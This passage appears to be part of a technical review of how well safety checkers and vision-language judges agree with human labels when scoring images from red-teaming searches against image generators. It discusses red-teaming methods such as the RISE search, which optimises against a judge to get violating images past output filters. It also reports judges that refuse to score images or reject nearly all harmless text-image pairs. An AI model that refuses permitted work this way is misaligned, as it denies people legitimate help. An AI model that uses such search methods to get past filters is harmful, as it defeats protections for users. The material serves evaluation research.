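Red-teaming adds another difficulty because its images all come from generators. LlavaGuard was trained on an academic image database and images from web searches, and Helff and colleagues say it would benefit from more synthetic examples. The SafeAtlas team included the output of seven image generators in its pool, partly because many harmful scenes are rare on the web.

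### Changing the policy but not the image

The most direct test of whether a checker uses its policy is to show it the same image under two policies that require different answers. A model that only recognises risky content will give the same answer both times.

LlavaGuard's policy exceptions are a limited version of this test. The published scores imply that the larger LlavaGuard model got about 89% of the exceptions right, while ImageGuard, which had learned one fixed policy, got about 17%. But every exception changes the correct answer from "unsafe" to "safe", so Llama Guard 3 Vision, which calls nearly everything safe, got about 100%. For the same reason, the test can't show whether a checker will enforce a new prohibition.

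Piao and colleagues used an image editor to make safe versions of unsafe images, changing only the offending detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled 62 pairs of original and edited images under five policies, ranging from one that permitted everything to one that prohibited even a kiss.

Under the most permissive policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM, still flagged more than half of the images. Fine-tuning it on the strictest policy raised F1 under that policy from 70.3 to 84.4 but made it flag even more images under the permissive one. A model fine-tuned on the permissive policy scored zero on the other four policies, but this result is less informative than it looks because every training label was "safe", so the model was trained to give only that answer.

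QwenGuard-7B, a model trained as a safety checker, scored 84.6 on LlavaGuard's test set but 43.6 on UnsafeBench. It flagged an image of a revolver in a museum even though the policy in its prompt allowed historical displays. When asked to count the approaching cars in a street scene, it replied with a safety assessment.

Song and colleagues built a harder test with 265 images and 2,000 image-policy pairs. Three VLMs recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed nudity or a medical setting. A program then applied each policy to those facts to calculate the correct answer. For example, a nude medical photograph is allowed under a policy for medical education but not under one for families. People who tried the task matched 88% to 90% of the calculated answers.

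The policy shift score is the percentage of paired cases in which a model gets both answers right, averaged over groups of cases with the same image and type of risk. Independent coin flips would score about 25, and a model that never changed its answer would score 0.

| Model | Accuracy | Policy shift score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 53.4 | 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 4.5 |
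| QwenGuard-7B | 47.2 | 9.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 |

The five existing checkers all scored well below chance, so they mostly gave the same answer under both policies. Piao and colleagues designed one of them, SafeGuard-VL, to adapt to new policies. The two general-purpose commercial models scored much higher.

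PolicyShiftGuard is the team's own model. Its training includes pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that blocks it and one with a policy that permits it. An extra loss applies unless the score for "unsafe" is higher under the blocking policy by a set margin *m*:

pair loss = max(0, *m* − [*s*(unsafe | blocking policy) − *s*(unsafe | permitting policy)])

For example, if the margin were 1 and the scores were 2.0 and 1.6, the loss would be 0.6. Removing this term lowered average F1 from 76.9 to 59.2, so much of the gain seems to come from the paired comparison.

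The model's advantage is smaller on policies it was not trained on. Its accuracy on these was 69.9%, compared with 78.3% for Gemini, although its policy shift score was still higher (70.4 against 55.9). A strong general-purpose model may therefore be the safer starting point for a red-teaming study with a new criterion.

SingGuard's developers also tested it on changed rules, using 500 cases for each of four combinations of old and new label. When a new rule made previously safe content unsafe, SingGuard's slow mode was right 57.0% of the time, against 38.0% for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. When a new rule made previously unsafe content safe, the figures were 72.2% and 73.8%. This suggests that new prohibitions are harder to apply than new permissions. However, the results aren't broken down by type of input, and SingGuard also checks text and conversations, so they are only indirect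 evidence about images.

### Blocking images in a product

An output filter in a product has to decide before the user sees the image, so speed limits the choice of method. Song and colleagues measured 0.16 seconds per decision for PolicyShiftGuard-7B and 3.3 seconds for GuardReasoner-VL-7B. SingGuard's hybrid mode compromises by accepting confident first verdicts and reasoning only about the remaining cases, which brings the average to 0.67 seconds.

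The filter must also avoid flagging acceptable images. Bai and colleagues built a test with 10,697 violating images and 29,966 harmless ones on sensitive subjects, such as medicine and art. The false positive rates below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Checker | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVAShield | 99.2% | 34.4% | 68% |
| SingGuard-8B | 96.1% | 69.7% | 15% |
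| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 72.1% | 69.1% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general-purpose) | 50.4% | 85.6% | 3% |

LLaVAShield, a checker for long conversations with images, finds almost every violation but would block two thirds of these harmless pictures. SingGuard-8B is much more selective but would still block about one in seven. Ordinary images should cause fewer errors than these deliberately difficult ones. The table omits SingGuard-4B's image results because the published figures are identical to its results on a multilingual text test, evidently by mistake.

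Product figures rarely allow the same calculation. OpenAI's catch rate for the image layer in ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers only images that its grader labeled as violations, so it can't show how often the filter blocks acceptable ones. The block rate for ChatGPT Images 2.5 can't show this either, because it doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones. Outside testers can't check whether a block was correct, because the product doesn't show them the images it withholds.

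OpenAI reports a volume of 3 billion images a week. At that volume, even a safety checker with a false positive rate of 0.1% would block roughly 3 million acceptable images every week.

### Why an evaluation may need a different threshold

Helff and colleagues note that the right threshold depends on the use. If a checker's score were a reliable probability of a violation, the operator could calculate the threshold from the costs of the two errors:

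threshold = cost of a wrong block ÷ (cost of a wrong block + cost of a missed violation)

An operator who considers a missed violation nine times as bad as a wrong block should block an image when the probability of a violation is 10% or more. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The ratio will differ between categories, since failing to block sexual abuse imagery does far more harm than failing to block a company logo. Most checkers' scores are not reliable probabilities, so the operator has to test several thresholds on labelled images.

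A false positive can block a user's image in a product, whereas in an evaluation it adds a violation that didn't happen and may send the planner in a useless direction. A false negative in an evaluation hides a weakness that the developer might have fixed. An evaluation also allows more time to check each image than a product does. Evaluators can reasonably set a low threshold for flagging images during the search and have people review the flagged images before anyone reports a result. The reviewers should also see a sample of unflagged images so that they can find violations the judge missed.

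The same checker should not be both the target's output filter and the judge. With the same policy and threshold, the filter would already have withheld every image the judge would flag, so the measured success rate would be close to zero no matter how many violations got through. A different checker trained on similar data may miss some of the same violations, so human labels are needed here too.

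## How closely judges match human labels on red-teaming images

Most of the accuracy figures above come from images collected or generated for benchmarks. The images in a red-teaming study are a different mix, because they come from prompts written to cause violations and have already passed the target's own filters. The RISE preprint (September 2026), by Kharlapenko and colleagues at the company White Circle, probably has the most detailed comparison of judges with people on such images. It also proposes a new red-teaming method, and part of the case for that method is that earlier ones relied on bad judges, so the team had an interest in how the comparison came out.

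### How the RISE team labelled its images

The roughly 1,300 images covered several generators, five categories of violation and different stages of the search. For the main nudity set, the team sorted images into bands by their score from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge it planned to use, and took extra images from the band at 0.7 and above. Where the team collected repeated labels, three or four people labelled each image independently.

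All the labellers were on the author team. Of their three labels, only "explicit violation" counted as a violation, so a judge's flag on a "borderline" image is a false positive, even if the generator's policy arguably prohibits the image. This rule lowers the measured precision of any judge that applies a broader definition of a violation.

The labellers worked without a detailed rubric or examples. Gemini received a written criterion that described the intermediate scores, which the team had revised during pilot runs after looking at false positives. Some of the disagreement between Gemini and the labellers may therefore come from their different instructions. The labellers also knew the study's purpose, although a strict standard lowers the success rates of both RISE and its rivals.

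### How often the labellers agreed

Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often several raters agree than they would by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all images. *P*ₑ is the share that would agree if each rater picked labels at random in the overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

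Suppose 60% of labels are "no or weak violation", 20% are "borderline" and 20% are "explicit violation". Two raters who picked labels at random in these proportions would agree 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). If pairs of real raters agree on 72% of the images, kappa is (0.72 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 0.50.

Kharlapenko and colleagues report a kappa of 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, depending on the generator. On 433 DALL·E 3 images from the other four categories, kappa was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. With the label proportions in the example, a kappa of 0.57 would mean that pairs of raters agree on 76% of images. A kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agree on 57%, only 13 percentage points more than chance.

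These kappas cover all three labels, so disagreement between "no or weak" and "borderline" lowers them even though neither label counts as a violation. Agreement on whether an image is an explicit violation could be higher or lower than these kappas.

Other teams report much better agreement. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that these raters were more careful, because their images were a random sample, which usually contains more clear cases than a sample weighted towards high judge scores. Choosing between two labels also leaves less room for disagreement than choosing among three.

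### Five judges on the same DALL·E 3 images

The DALL·E 3 nudity set has 189 images, 53 of which are violations. The table compares Gemini with four judges from earlier red-teaming papers: InternVL2, NudeNet and two classifiers built on CLIP. The counts are calculated from the published rates, and the last row shows the score for flagging every image.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Images flagged | Violations among them |
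|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 55 | 37 |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 120 | 42 |
| Q16-CLIP | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 111 | 30 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 24 | 6 |
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 6 | 4 |
| Flag every image | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 189 | 53 |

NudeNet and Gemini have the same precision, but NudeNet flagged only about six images and missed 49 of the 53 violations. One fewer false positive would have raised its precision to 0.80. InternVL2 found slightly more violations than Gemini, but it also produced 78 false positives, compared with Gemini's 18.

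InternVL2's F1 is only just above that of a program that flags every image, and the two CLIP classifiers fall below it. Of three detectors from the ART system, one flagged every image, one found no violations, and the third reached an F1 of 0.43. A study that relied on any of these judges would have produced an unreliable count of violations.

The comparison somewhat favors Gemini, however. Gemini had the strict criterion and a threshold of 0.7 that the team chose using human labels, while the older judges ran with the thresholds from earlier papers. If the team chose the threshold on the same images it used for the test, Gemini's figures are also somewhat inflated. The table is good evidence that the judging set-ups in earlier papers were poor, but much weaker evidence of what InternVL2 could do with an equally careful set-up, given how much CLUE improved InternVL2's results.

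Percentage agreement, like accuracy, can be high even when a checker misses most violations. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* also compared three safety checkers with its human labels, and the checkers matched the labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. The checker supplied with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, had the lowest agreement. It found 11% of the violations in the DALL·E 3 nudity set, yet it would have agreed with the human labels on about 73% of all the images in that set.

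### Results by category and generator

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested Gemini on 13 combinations of generator and category. The generators were OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2, and the commercial service Leonardo.ai. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Generator and category | Violations / images | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if every image is flagged | False positive rate |
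|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leonardo.ai, nudity | 137 / 258 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3, nudity | 53 / 189 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 13% |
| Nano Banana Pro, nudity | 26 / 164 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 13% |
| GPT-Image-2, nudity | 21 / 64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 16% |
| Nano Banana 2, nudity | 22 / 87 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 25% |
| DALL·E 3, graphic violence | 25 / 130 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 18% |
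| GPT-Image-2, graphic violence | 20 / 79 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 34% |
| Nano Banana 2, graphic violence | 20 / 104 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 29% |
| DALL·E 3, self-injury | 19 / 112 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 14% |
| GPT-Image-2, self-injury | 39 / 76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 24% |
| Nano Banana 2, self-injury | 64 / 100 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 8% |
| DALL·E 3, hate | 25 / 100 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 32% |
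| DALL·E 3, suicide | 19 / 91 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 11% |

On DALL·E 3, Gemini did better on nudity than on any other category. Its precision across the other four categories was 0.49, so the labellers judged that about half of the images it flagged were not explicit violations. On each of the three generators, between 47% and 62% of Gemini's flags for graphic violence were wrong.

InternVL2 found every violation in the three graphic-violence sets, but only because it flagged most of the images. It flagged about 74 of 79 from GPT-Image-2, 100 of 104 from Nano Banana 2 and 96 of 130 from DALL·E 3. Its output on these sets was almost useless for telling violations from other images.

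Violence and self-harm depend more on context than nudity does, as the example of the cook with sauce on both hands showed. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which studies stereotypes in generated images, found a similar divide. Human and VLM ratings correlated at 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age, which are comparatively easy to see. For the remaining categories, the correlation was 0.51 with one VLM and 0.60 with another, though this part of the test used only 72 image ratings.

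Agreement among human labelers doesn't predict the judge's accuracy very well. Hate had the lowest kappa of the four categories, yet Gemini's F1 was higher on hate than on self-injury or suicide. Small samples may partly explain this. Gemini's recall of 0.37 on suicide means it found 7 of 19 violations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 59%.

F1 can be misleading when most images are violations, as with the self-injury images from Nano Banana 2. Gemini was correct on 93% of the images it flagged, and it wrongly flagged only about 3 of the 36 images that weren't violations. Yet its F1 of 0.71 is lower than that of a program that flags everything. InternVL2 flagged about 95 of the 100 images and got an F1 of 0.79, but Gemini's output would be far more useful to anyone deciding which images to count or review.

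The table omits the labels for hate and suicide on GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, which are even more limited. One person labelled 60 images per run, half with Gemini scores from 0.5 to 0.6 and half with scores of 0.7 or more. Precision was 0.60 to 0.63. Recall can't be properly measured from these samples because nobody checked images scoring below 0.5 for violations.

### Fourteen VLMs on 582 images

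Kharlapenko and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with 13 other VLMs, all accessed through cloud services. The test set had 582 sexual-content images from Leonardo.ai, DALL·E 3 and Nano Banana Pro. A majority of human labelers marked 216 of them as violations. These are the results at a threshold of 0.7.

| Judge | Scored | Refused or failed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
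| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 581 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 581 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 582 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 581 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 582 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 582 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Pixtral Large | 579 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 575 | 7 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 579 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
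| Seed 2.0 lite | 429 | 160 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Seed 2.0 mini | 429 | 160 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 354 | 242 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 333 | 261 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40 | 571 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Among the judges that scored nearly every image, the top three are too close to rank. With 216 violations, the uncertainty in recall alone is about five percentage points either way. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer violations, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview raised fewer false alarms.

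A newer or larger model was not necessarily a better judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was almost always right when it flagged an image but missed 70% of the violations, and GPT-4.1-mini did far better than GPT-4.1. These results come partly from using one threshold for every model. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.64 to 0.75, so anyone who changes the judge should also choose a new threshold.

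Kimi K2.5 has the highest F1 in the table, but that score was calculated from only 40 images and should be ignored. In six rows, the scored, refused and failed images add up to more than 582, including 611 for Kimi. Repeated attempts on the same image could explain this, though the preprint gives no reason. The models that often refused or failed may also have scored an unusual subset of the images, so their precision and recall shouldn't be ranked with the others'.

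Six other judges agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 75% to 84% of the images, with GPT-4.1-mini agreeing most often. Kharlapenko and colleagues checked this because the RISE search optimises against Gemini's scores and might have found weaknesses peculiar to that model. If GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini had each flagged as many images as they did, but at random, they would have agreed on about 51%, so chance doesn't explain their agreement. Both models could still make the same errors, which only a comparison with human labels can reveal.

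### The effect of choosing images by judge score

The team selected many of these images using Gemini's scores, which affects the results for Gemini and for the judges compared with it. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 images, Gemini flags 100, of which 60 are violations, and misses another 45 violations among the other 900. Its true recall is 60 ÷ 105, or 57%.

Labelling all 1,000 images is too much work, so the testers label the 100 flagged images and a random 100 of the rest. The random 100 contain about 5 violations, so recall in the labelled sample is 60 ÷ 65, or 92%. Precision is still 60%, but the false positive rate rises from 4.5% to 30% because the sample leaves out most of the acceptable images that Gemini passed.

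The testers could correct this by weighting each labelled image by the number of images it represents. In the example, each unflagged image would count nine times. The published RISE figures are consistent with unweighted counts, so Gemini's recall and false positive rate over a whole run are both probably lower than the tables show.

The effect on the other judges is harder to predict. The sample includes many of Gemini's false positives, on which another model can easily do better. It includes relatively few images that Gemini scored low, so it leaves out many violations that only another model would have found and many acceptable images that only another model would have flagged. The comparison shows which models are usable alternatives for checking images that Gemini has already selected. Testers would need a random sample of images from a new search to find the best judge for it.

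### Why strong filters leave harder images

A target's output filter removes the violations it detects most easily. Those that get through tend to be less obvious, and acceptable images that look somewhat like violations often get through too. The next example, again with invented numbers, shows how this filtering affects a judge's agreement with human labels when the judge's behaviour stays the same.

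| Type of image | Before the filter | After the filter | Share the judge flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Obvious violation | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| Subtle violation | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Acceptable, but resembles a violation | 100 | 80 | 30% |
| Plainly acceptable | 600 | 600 | 1% |

Without the filter, the judge finds 250 of the 300 violations and wrongly flags 36 images, for a recall of 83% and a precision of 87%. With the filter, it finds about 45 of the remaining 70 violations and wrongly flags 30 images. Recall falls to 65% and precision to 60%. The false positive rate hardly changes (from 5% to 4%), so the loss of precision comes almost entirely from the lower base rate.

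The RISE results for nudity fit this pattern. Leonardo.ai has much weaker protection than DALL·E 3. During the RISE search, 46% of prompts on Leonardo.ai produced an image that Gemini scored at 0.7 or more, compared with 12% on DALL·E 3. Gemini's F1 was 0.81 on the Leonardo.ai images and 0.69 on the DALL·E 3 images. Its false positive rate was about 13% on both, and its recall was 0.76 on Leonardo.ai and 0.70 on DALL·E 3, a difference within sampling error.

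Most of the difference in F1 therefore comes from the base rate, which was 53% in the Leonardo.ai set and 28% in the DALL·E 3 set. Gemini's F1 would have been about 0.72 if it had kept its recall and false positive rate from the Leonardo.ai set on a set with DALL·E 3's base rate. The trend continues in the Nano Banana Pro set, where the base rate was 16%, the false positive rate was the same and F1 was 0.60.

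This is consistent with filters having an effect but doesn't prove that they do. The base rates in these sets depend partly on how many high-scoring images the team chose to label, and the generators differ in style and in the prompts they received. A proper test would have people label both the images that one generator's filter blocks and those it passes. For a commercial product, only the company that runs it could do this.

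*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language models as judges of other models' text answers to adversarial prompts. It used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of attack and model, which removes the effect of the base rate and gives a clearer view of the judge's own behaviour. Judges that did well on ordinary harmful text were less accurate on the output of attacks, and their scores often failed to rank harmful answers above harmless ones. Image judges may not have the same weakness, but validating them on ordinary unsafe images is not enough to rule it out.

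A study of social media posts comes closer to the image problem. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts containing text and images, and gave several VLMs the platform's policy. One group was a random sample of 1,000 posts. Another was the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled but that most resembled ones it had labelled as harmful. These posts are a reasonable analogy for images that resemble violations and have passed a filter.

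| Judge and posts | Violations | Precision | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5, random | 2.7% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.5, similar to harmful posts | 34.6% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6, random | 2.7% | 0.31 | 0.58 | 4% |
| GPT-5.6, similar to harmful posts | 34.6% | 0.72 | 0.86 | 18% |

Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged acceptable posts about eight times as often when they resembled harmful ones. Its precision was still higher in that group because violations were much more common. Precision alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the model performed better on the difficult posts. The recall figures for random posts mean little because that sample contained only about 27 violations.

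### Evidence on models released since mid-2026

The most recent models in the RISE comparison include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As of early October 2026, the published evidence on later models comes from related tasks. One source is the Bluesky study. Another is *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests image generators on images that are dangerous because of what they help people do, typically diagrams that explain a dangerous procedure and forged documents.

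Three VLMs (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3) scored each image from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the prompt, how fully it showed the requested harm and how usable it would be for the harmful purpose. Zhu and colleagues averaged the three models' scores and compared them with the average scores from three human raters on 300 images. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.94, and the model and human scores differed by 0.20 to 0.35 points on average.

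Agreement was much closer than in the RISE study, but the task was easier in several ways. Averaging three judges and three raters cancels out some individual errors. The judges also saw the prompt and a description of the intended harm, so they knew what to look for. The generators refused only 2.45% of the requests on average, so filters had removed very little. Close average scores don't guarantee correct verdicts, since an error of 0.3 points can move an image across a threshold.

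*FVH-Bench* also tests yes-or-no verdicts on 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same types. GPT-5.4 found 62.6% of the harmful images when it received a general safety policy, and 90.8% when a program checked separate conditions for each kind of harm. It flagged none of the harmless images either way, but the researchers had chosen these as harmless controls, and a red-teaming search would produce more doubtful cases. Improving the procedure raised detection by 28 percentage points with the same model, so a team that moves to a newer VLM should expect to retest its criterion along with the model.

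### Disagreement about what is unsafe

All of these comparisons treat the human label as correct, even though the people in the RISE study often disagreed. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) examined such disagreement in a much larger and more varied group. Its DIVE dataset contains 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images, rated by 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. For most pairs, 20 to 30 people rated the harm to themselves and to others.

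Agreement was low, with an overall reliability of 0.24, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. Reliability would be higher for ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. DIVE is therefore a poor guide to image safety in general, but quite a good one to the borderline images that a red-teaming search produces.

Harm scores differed modestly between groups. If a woman and a man rated the same image, the woman had a 55% chance of giving the higher harm score. If a Black rater and a White rater did, the Black rater had a 57% chance of giving the higher score. When raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image, these chances were only 52% and 53%.

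When a panel is small, such differences can change an image's label. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group would probably label unsafe and everyone else would probably label safe. Among the 450 images about bias, they found 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups. When they compared women with men, they found 9 to 14 in each category of harm. The make-up of a panel therefore matters most for hate and stereotypes and much less for nudity.

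*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) compared a diverse group of raters with expert raters. The two groups disagreed more about bias than about sexual or violent content. The experts labelled some violent images unsafe that the diverse raters considered safe, so they weren't always the more lenient group.

Trained raters and automated checkers also disagreed with one another on the DIVE images. People trained in safety policy labelled 24% of the pairs unsafe, LlavaGuard 34% and ShieldGemma 25%, but only 9% got that label from all three. All three missed many of the images about bias that the diverse raters flagged. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small VLM which demographic group to represent, the rank correlation between its ratings and that group's was only about 0.23, too low for it to substitute for diverse raters.

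DIVE asked people how harmful an image was, whereas red-teaming studies test whether an image breaks a particular rule. People can find a picture offensive and still agree that the policy allows it. Policy raters are therefore the better standard for a precise rule about nudity. A rule against dehumanising content, though, requires raters to judge what counts as dehumanising, and their answers may well depend on who they are. The RISE labels for hate came from three members of one company's research team.

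Disagreement among labellers also limits how well any judge can score. If 20% of the images in a set were so ambiguous that a new panel would reverse the label half the time, a judge that was right about all the remaining images would still match only about 90% of the labels. Kharlapenko and colleagues accept that unclear labels explain part of Gemini's low precision outside nudity. They could estimate how much by comparing each labeller with the majority of the others and checking whether Gemini does any worse than a person.

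## Errors that vision-language judges make

Judges that scored the same images against the same labels got very different results, so unclear labels can't explain all of the disagreement between judges and people. VLMs also misread images, give too much weight to the wrong evidence, refuse to answer, and return scores that cluster near a threshold. Some of these errors mainly produce false positives, and others false negatives.

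### Harmless images that resemble violations

Kharlapenko and colleagues describe actual images similar to the example of the cook with sauce on both hands, in which a red liquid resembles blood but the surrounding objects suggest a harmless explanation.

InternVL2 also flagged most of the images in two of their nudity sets, about 60 of 64 from GPT-Image-2 and about 72 of 87 from Nano Banana 2, although people found only 21 and 22 violations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 22 and 36. It avoided most of InternVL2's false positives, but it missed five more violations than InternVL2 did from GPT-Image-2 and one more from Nano Banana 2.

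The team addressed these errors mainly by revising the criterion during the pilot runs. The team also preferred Gemini because weaker judges had rewarded more harmless look-alikes in those runs. InternVL2 ran without the revised criterion, so it is unclear from the comparison how much of the improvement comes from the wording.

*SafetyPairs* (2025) offers a more direct test for this error. Like the test by Piao and colleagues, it uses an editing model to change only the policy-violating feature of an unsafe image. A judge that responds to the general look of a scene will give both versions the same verdict, so it will either flag the safe one or pass the unsafe one.

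The study found that the image encoders of VLMs struggle to tell such pairs of images apart. Improving the question has limited benefit if the encoder gives the language model nearly the same information about both images. Training small safety checkers on the pairs reduced the number of examples they needed to learn a policy. The same approach could help a team that has to adapt a checker to a new criterion with few labelled images.

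### Missed details

The correct verdict may depend on a very small part of the image. If a judge misses a short cut on a cook's hand, it produces a false negative. If it misses the pan of tomatoes beside him, it may mistake tomato for blood and produce a false positive.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B noticed small errors in generated images. The models judged how well an image fitted its prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety verdicts, but both tasks require a judge to notice details.

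The team generated images for 750 prompts and used an editing model to introduce errors, such as a changed colour, a misplaced object or a shadow that points towards the light. People checked the edits and kept those that made the image slightly but definitely worse. Separately, they kept harmless edits that should not affect the score. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Procedure | Errors missed | Harmless edits with an unchanged verdict |
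|---|---:|---:|
| Score one image, no further guidance | 46–55% | 55–68% |
| Score one image on defined aspects | 33–47% | 43–60% |
| Choose between two images, no further guidance | 32–36% | 20–35% |
| Choose between two images on defined aspects | 18–26% | 11–19% |

Most red-teaming judges score one image at a time, which was the least reliable way to find errors. Asking for separate scores on defined aspects of the image helped, but adding a general scoring guide made little difference.

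The improvement looks smaller when compared with the results for harmless edits. When Gemini scored one image without further guidance, its score stayed the same for 46.2% of the faulty edits and 54.7% of the harmless ones. These figures are so close that a change in Gemini's score is weak evidence of an error. When Gemini scored defined aspects, the figures fell to 33.0% and 43.3%, so it caught more errors partly because it changed its score more often whether or not there was an error. The measure also counts any changed score as a detected error, so some detections may be due to chance.

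Khan and colleagues recommend having judges choose between two images on defined aspects, the method that found the most errors. However, the judges then usually preferred one image even when both were equally good. A red-teaming study also needs to establish whether an image breaks a rule. This method can identify which of two images comes closer to a violation, but both images might still comply with the rule.

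More reasoning did not reliably help the judges. When they scored single images, a medium amount of reasoning worked best, and a high amount led them to miss many errors. The judges also sometimes described an error in their written justification without lowering the score. Searching the justifications for such cases recovered only a few more errors in this study.

### Too much weight on the text or the image

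A judge that receives text with the image may base its verdict on only one of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can't See the Forest for the Trees*, studied this with 1,500 image-sentence pairs. In 1,000, the image and the sentence are harmless separately but unsafe together. In the other 500, one of them looks unsafe but the pair is harmless, as when "Shoot!!" accompanies a picture of people playing basketball.

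In one study, nine VLMs judged whether a sentence was safe given the image paired with it. People answered correctly 92.9% of the time. GPT-4V, released in 2023, accepted 36.1% of the unsafe pairs in the main categories and rejected roughly 60% of the harmless ones. (The paper gives slightly inconsistent figures for the harmless pairs.) In one case, GPT-4V rejected a question about building a weapon even though the image showed Minecraft characters. The most common cause of failure the study identified was judging from only part of the evidence.

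Claude 3 had the highest overall accuracy of the nine models, at 66.7%, but it did so by rejecting nearly every pair, including 98.9% of the harmless ones. A program that rejected every pair would also score 66.7%, because two thirds of the pairs are unsafe.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then tried several remedies. The last column of the table is the average of the two accuracies, which would be 50% for a judge that guessed.

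| Model and remedy | Unsafe pairs correct | Harmless pairs correct | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, told to consider the sentence in the context of the image | 86.6% → 87.9% | 22.7% → 28.4% | 55% → 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same instruction | 75.0% → 75.0% | 39.3% → 52.2% | 57% → 64% |
| GPT-4o, told to answer safely | 86.6% → 88.2% | 22.7% → 21.9% | 55% → 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual contrastive decoding | 96.8% → 88.2% | 6.0% → 15.3% | 51% → 52% |
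| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned to reason about images | 90.9% → 58.1% | 13.7% → 35.6% | 52% → 47% |

The instruction to consider the image was the simplest remedy and worked better than most of the others. Telling GPT-4o to answer safely made it only slightly stricter. Visual contrastive decoding compares the model's output for the original image with its output for a noisy copy, to give the image more influence. It made LLaVA accept more pairs of both kinds but hardly improved its ability to distinguish them. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on Qwen2-VL, but it improved an older model, InstructBLIP, on both kinds of pair.

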